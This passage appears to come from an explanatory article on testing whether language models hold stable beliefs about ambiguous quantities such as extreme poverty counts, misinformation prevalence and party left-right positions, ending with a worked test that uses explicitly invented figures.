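The World Bank publishes a poverty count and the rules behind it, so researchers can at least compare a model's figure with that count. Comparison is harder for the share of misinformation on social media, because somebody has to judge whether each post is misinformation. It is harder still for a political party's position between left and right, which has no unit of measurement.

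### Extreme poverty

There seems to be no published study of the extreme poverty counts that AI models give. The nearest evidence concerns population. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models how many people live in census tracts, the areas into which the US Census Bureau divides a county, and in the smaller "block groups" that make up each tract. The populations of a tract's block groups must add up to the tract's population, so the models' answers can be checked for consistency without knowing the true figures.

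The models' population figures for block groups didn't sum to their figures for the tracts containing them. For 30 tracts around Chicago, the sum differed from the model's own tract figure by a median of 12.0 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6 percent for Grok 4.7. Random variation between runs would explain only about 5 or 6 percent. More reasoning made GPT-6.1 Sol's answers more repeatable but no more consistent with each other. In a larger sample, some tracts had only one block group, so both names referred to the same area. Three GPT models gave these areas 17 to 29 percent fewer people when the prompt called them block groups than when it called them tracts.

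Shah and colleagues attribute this to the models moving their answers towards a typical size for that kind of area when they are unsure. This is sensible for each area on its own, but it means the estimates don't add up. People guessing the same populations might well do the same, so the mismatch doesn't show that the models had no view about any area. It does suggest that they were estimating each figure afresh rather than recalling it from one stored table.

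Under any fixed poverty line, the counts for a region's countries must also add up to the count for the region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 100 million extremely poor people for a region, but 40, 25 and 15 million for its only three countries. Those add up to 80 million, 20 million short of the regional figure. The model may have used $3.00 a day for the region and $2.15 for the countries, or it may have estimated each place separately and badly. If naming the same line in all four questions closes the gap, the gap came from using different lines.

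Researchers who can read a model's activations could gather all four kinds of evidence for each named poverty line, but they would still have no correct answer to the question that names no line. The Bank's 2025 revision makes it useful to compare a model trained before it with a similar one trained well after it. If the newer model gives a higher figure when no line is named, but about the same count of people below $2.15 a day, it has probably adopted the new official line without changing its view of people's living standards.

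### The share of misinformation

The best recent figures for misinformation come from *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026). Professional fact-checkers classified nearly 3,000 posts in each of four languages, collected from six platforms in March and April 2025. A post counted as misinformation if it stated or clearly implied a "verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm", even if its author didn't mean to deceive.

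The researchers calculated the share in two ways. For their main figure, they divided the misinformation by all posts that the fact-checkers labelled as misinformation, credible or unverifiable. For the alternative, they divided it by all posts in the sample, including sport, recipes, abuse and "borderline" posts, which support a misleading narrative without necessarily saying anything false. The table gives both figures, with 95 percent ranges.

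| Language | Share of misinformation, credible and unverifiable posts (%) | Share of all posts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 19.8 (16.7–23.1) | 12.9 (10.9–15.6) |
| Slovak | 8.9 (5.5–16.3) | 5.9 (3.5–10.0) |
| Polish | 6.6 (4.0–9.2) | 3.8 (2.2–5.0) |
| Spanish | 5.0 (3.2–7.2) | 2.4 (1.7–3.7) |

These ranges cover sampling error, the choice of search keywords and the labelling errors of junior fact-checkers, but not disagreement over the definition. The two ranges for French don't overlap, so someone who read "16.7 to 23.1 percent" as the full uncertainty about French misinformation would exclude every value in the other range.

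The allowance for labelling errors comes closest to covering uncertainty about the definition. A senior fact-checker independently labelled a fifth of the posts, the two labellers discussed any disagreements, and the calculation treats the label they settled on as correct. The allowance therefore reflects how hard the definition is to apply, but not the view that borderline posts mislead people just as badly and should count as misinformation too.

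Some claims hold in both columns. French has the highest share and Spanish the lowest in each, so a model could reasonably believe that misinformation was more common in the French sample than in the Spanish one without believing that any one figure is the share in either.

As with poverty, there is little evidence about what share models would state for fake news, but more is known about how they label individual claims. When Mamaev and colleagues had models apply four definitions of fake news, Gemma labeled at least 77 percent of the claims indeterminate and at most 2.8 percent fake under every definition. Any total from those labels would depend almost entirely on how one counted the indeterminate claims.

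### Counting the doubtful cases both ways

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose a way to report a total without deciding the doubtful cases. They count every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes:

lowest share = clear cases of yes / all texts

highest share = (clear cases of yes + ambiguous texts) / all texts.

If 24 of 200 posts are clearly misinformation, 136 clearly aren't and 40 could go either way, the share of misinformation lies between 12 percent (24/200) and 32 percent (64/200). The width of that range, 20 percentage points, equals the share of ambiguous posts (40/200).

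To find the ambiguous posts in a large collection, researchers can have several models label every post and flag those on which the models disagree. This works because models and people tend to disagree about the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders. In the studies where the coders agreed most, the models' agreement with one coder was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed and 0.66 on texts where they disagreed. People then check a random sample of the collection to correct the flags. If the check implies that unflagged ambiguous posts make up another 10 percent of the collection, the range in the example widens from 20 points to 30.

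Better instructions can also remove some of the ambiguity. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one study, the human coders' reliability rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a measure where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The range gives researchers a limited check on a model's own estimate. If a model is given the 200 posts and estimates that 45 percent are misinformation, the estimate is wrong however the doubtful posts are classified. Estimates of 15 and 25 percent both fall within the range, so the check can't rule out either. Researchers also need a separate range for each definition, because a post that is clearly acceptable under one may be clearly misinformation under another. The check is of little use for Gemma's fake-news labels, where the range would run from under 3 percent to at least 77 percent.

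Researchers could test whether a model uses its estimate by asking it how many human reviewers a platform should hire, and they could reword the question to see whether it keeps the estimate. They could also check its probabilities for individual posts against fact-checkers' labels. A probe trained on those labels would only learn the definition behind them, as with the unemployment rates. But there is no agreed list of what belongs in the numerator and the denominator.

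### A party's place between left and right

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) had models score each sentence of 18 British party manifestos on economic policy, from 0 ("extremely left") to 100 ("extremely right"), then averaged the scores to place each manifesto. Although the prompt didn't define left or right, the best models' placements correlated above 0.90 with those of political scientists.

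Adding a long description of left-wing and right-wing economic policy gave similar results. The models' own notion may already have matched the description, or the models may not have used it. To tell which, researchers would have to supply a different definition and see whether the scores changed.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the numbers are right. If experts place three parties at 20, 50 and 80 and a model places them at 48, 50 and 52, the correlation is a perfect 1. These models were given the manifesto, so the result shows that they can rate a text, not that they already had a view about the party.

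Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties had emphasised particular issues in their manifestos, without giving the models any text. Unlike a left-right position, emphasis has a unit, the percentage of the manifesto that trained coders assigned to the issue.

The models were much better at comparing parties than at rating them individually. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, they were right 58.1 percent of the time, while always naming the same party would have scored 22.2 percent. When asked to place one party at one of four levels of emphasis, they were right 22.4 percent of the time, below the 37.9 percent for always giving the same level. They usually rated emphasis too high. They scored 95.6 percent when the prompt contained the correct levels, so they could use the scale. Attia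 and Chudziak suggest that writers compare parties far more often than they quantify manifestos, so models learn how parties rank on an issue but not how much each one emphasises it.

A difference in meaning can look like ignorance, as with the coders' category "Economic Goals". It covers only general economic statements that fit nowhere more specific, so a party with detailed economic plans scores low on it. Every model confidently gave such parties a high score, presumably because it interpreted "economic goals" in the ordinary sense. The researchers left the category out of their main results.

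Comparisons also suit left and right better than scores do. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated a study by Di Leo and colleagues in which models saw pairs of European party names and chose the more right-wing party. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for such data, turns the choices into scores:

P(A is chosen as more right-wing than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two parties' scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. The distances depend on how firmly the model chooses: a probability of 75 percent means a gap of 1.1, and 99 percent means a gap of 4.6. Models differ greatly in this. On these comparisons, 74 percent of the probabilities from GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. Two models could therefore put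 every party in the same order but at very different distances.

Even the order of the parties depends on whether researchers rank them by experts' judgements, voters' judgements or the content of their manifestos. According to Attia and Chudziak, the positions that Di Leo and colleagues obtained from party names were close to the expert surveys and furthest from the manifestos. So the models' unstated notion of "right-wing" may be closer to a party's reputation than to its written programme.

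A model can fail tests on such comparisons, for example by placing party A to the right of B, B to the right of C and C to the right of A. Researchers can also ask the model which parties would make natural coalition partners, look for an internal direction that orders the parties, and compare the model's probabilities with expert rankings. But a score of 62 is no more correct than 58 until someone anchors the scale, for example by fixing one named party at 0 and another at 100.

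### When the model chooses the meaning

A model that replies "62" or "about 700 million" has chosen one meaning of an open term without stating it. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle or contest its meaning. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts", after state law banned such books from school libraries.

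People and institutions also choose how to interpret open terms, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to do so to be useful. They worry more about models because one model's interpretation reaches very many people, who tend to take its reply as final. Institutional decisions also usually come from named people following a known procedure, so others can challenge them. The World Bank, for example, published its reasons for the $3.00 line, and anyone can dispute them. A user who sees only "about 700 million" doesn't know that the figure depends on such a choice.

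A model might have a well-supported count of the poor for every poverty line and still report only one, so ambiguity collapse is not evidence that the model lacks beliefs.

Researchers often use language models to measure social concepts without defining them. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 tasks. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it. In one prompt, they asked whether a post was "offensive" without saying what counted as offensive. Only four tasks used prompts with detailed rules for what to include and exclude.

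Eight tasks reported no validation. Twenty-eight of the other 42 used only one kind, most often a comparison with another set of labels for the same concept. Agreement with human labels is useful, but if nobody defined "offensive" for the humans either, it shows only that people and the model read the word similarly, not what they took it to mean.

Getting the same result repeatedly doesn't show that a test measures the intended quantity. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a Qwen model read 348 submissions to a European Union consultation on regulating AI and rate each for concern about safety. The ratings barely changed over five runs, with an intraclass correlation above 0.99. Yet they had almost no correlation (0.03) with the concern the same organisations reported in a survey. The researchers think the model was rating how prominently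 a text expressed concern, which depends partly on whom the organisation wants to impress.

### A worked test

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model believes its figure for the number of extremely poor people in a country of 50 million. All the numbers here are invented. The researchers choose four definitions: living on less than $2.15 a day, living on less than $3.00 a day, falling below the country's own poverty line, and acute poverty as the United Nations measures it. They also write a version that says only "extreme poverty". They put each version into five wordings and ask in three ways:

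- **A figure.** How many people are poor by this measure?
- **Threshold choices.** The government will open an emergency fund if more than X million people are poor by this measure. Should it open the fund? The researchers vary X from 5 to 16 in steps of 0.5 and find the point where the answer changes from yes to no.
- **An allocation.** The government will divide $1.8 billion equally among everyone who is poor by this measure. How much should each person receive? Dividing the budget by the payment gives the count that the model is using.

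This makes 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 combinations, and the researchers run each one 20 times in separate conversations. They tell the model to put its answer on a labelled last line. This matters because Attia and Chudziak found that their models' orderings and placements agreed on the top party 86 percent of the time when they read the answer from such a line, but only 58 percent when a program picked it out of ordinary prose.

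The table gives the average figure, in millions, for each wording.

| Definition | Wording 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $2.15 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.020 |
| Below $3.00 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 0.052 |
| National line | 11.5 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 0.108 |
| UN acute poverty | 14.0 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 0.452 |

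The spread within definitions is the average of the four variances, 0.158, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.4 million. The spread between definitions is the variance of the four means around their average of 10.5:

(4.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 4.5²) / 4 = 11.25,

or a standard deviation of about 3.4 million. Nearly 99 percent of the total variance therefore comes from the definitions. (This is the same split as for the two definitions of a protest, but here it describes how the model's answers vary, not how uncertain the model is.)

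The model's decisions agree with its figures. Its answers to the threshold question change at 6.25, 9.25, 11.75 and 14.75 million. Its payments of $295, $198, $152 and $125 imply counts of 6.1, 9.1, 11.8 and 14.4 million. So the model has a steady figure for each definition and uses it. Checking calibration would require probabilities for many countries, and looking for internal states would require access to the model's activations.

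The next table shows three results that the researchers might get when they ask about "extreme poverty" and name no definition.

| | Follows one definition | Lies between several | Wanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures for the five wordings | 9.1, 8.8, 9.0, 9.3, 8.8 | 10.4, 10.6, 10.5, 10.7, 10.3 | 6.1, 14.8, 9.2, 11.9, 8.0 |
| Mean | 9.0 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Distance of the mean from the $2.15, $3.00, national and UN figures | 3.0, 0, 3.0, 6.0 | 4.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 | 4.0, 1.0, 2.0, 5.0 |
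| Threshold where yes becomes no | 9.25 | 10.75 | No clear point between 6 and 15 |
| Count implied by the payment | 9.1 | 10.4 | 6.2 to 14.4, depending on wording |

**The figure follows one definition.** The simplest explanation is that the model believes about 9 million people live on less than $3.00 a day, and takes "extreme poverty" to mean this. It may use that line because it thinks people usually mean it, without thinking the line is right. The match could also be a coincidence, so the researchers should repeat the test for other countries. They can also tell the model that the surveys missed 2 million people who live on between $2.15 and $3.00 a day. If the model accepts this and is using the $3.00 line, the figure it gives for "extreme poverty" when no line is specified should rise to 11 million. If the figure is a remembered statistic unconnected to the line, it would stay at 9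 million.

**The figure lies between several definitions.** The researchers should look at the individual conversations before the averages, since ten answers of 6 million and ten of 15 million also average 10.5 million. If the individual answers are close to 10.5 million, the researchers can use the missing 2 million people again. Counting them would add 2 million to the totals for the $3.00 line and the higher national line, and leave the other two unchanged. A model that averages the four definitions should therefore move to 11.5 million, and one that uses a poverty line the researchers didn't think of, somewhere between $3.00 and the national line, should move to 12.5 million. A model that is repeating an old statistic should not change its answer. If the model is averaging, its answer is steady and affects its decisions, but that answer isn't the number of poor people by any of the four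 definitions.

**The figure varies.** The mean of 10.0 million is misleading, because it is closest to the $3.00 figure of about 9 million but only one of the five answers is near that figure. The standard deviation is 3.0 million when the question gives no definition and about 0.4 million when it gives one, so the model isn't simply ignorant about poverty in this country. Four of the five answers are close to the figure for some definition, which suggests that the wording affects which definition the model adopts. The researchers could report what the model believes under each definition, but they would have no single belief to report about "extreme poverty".
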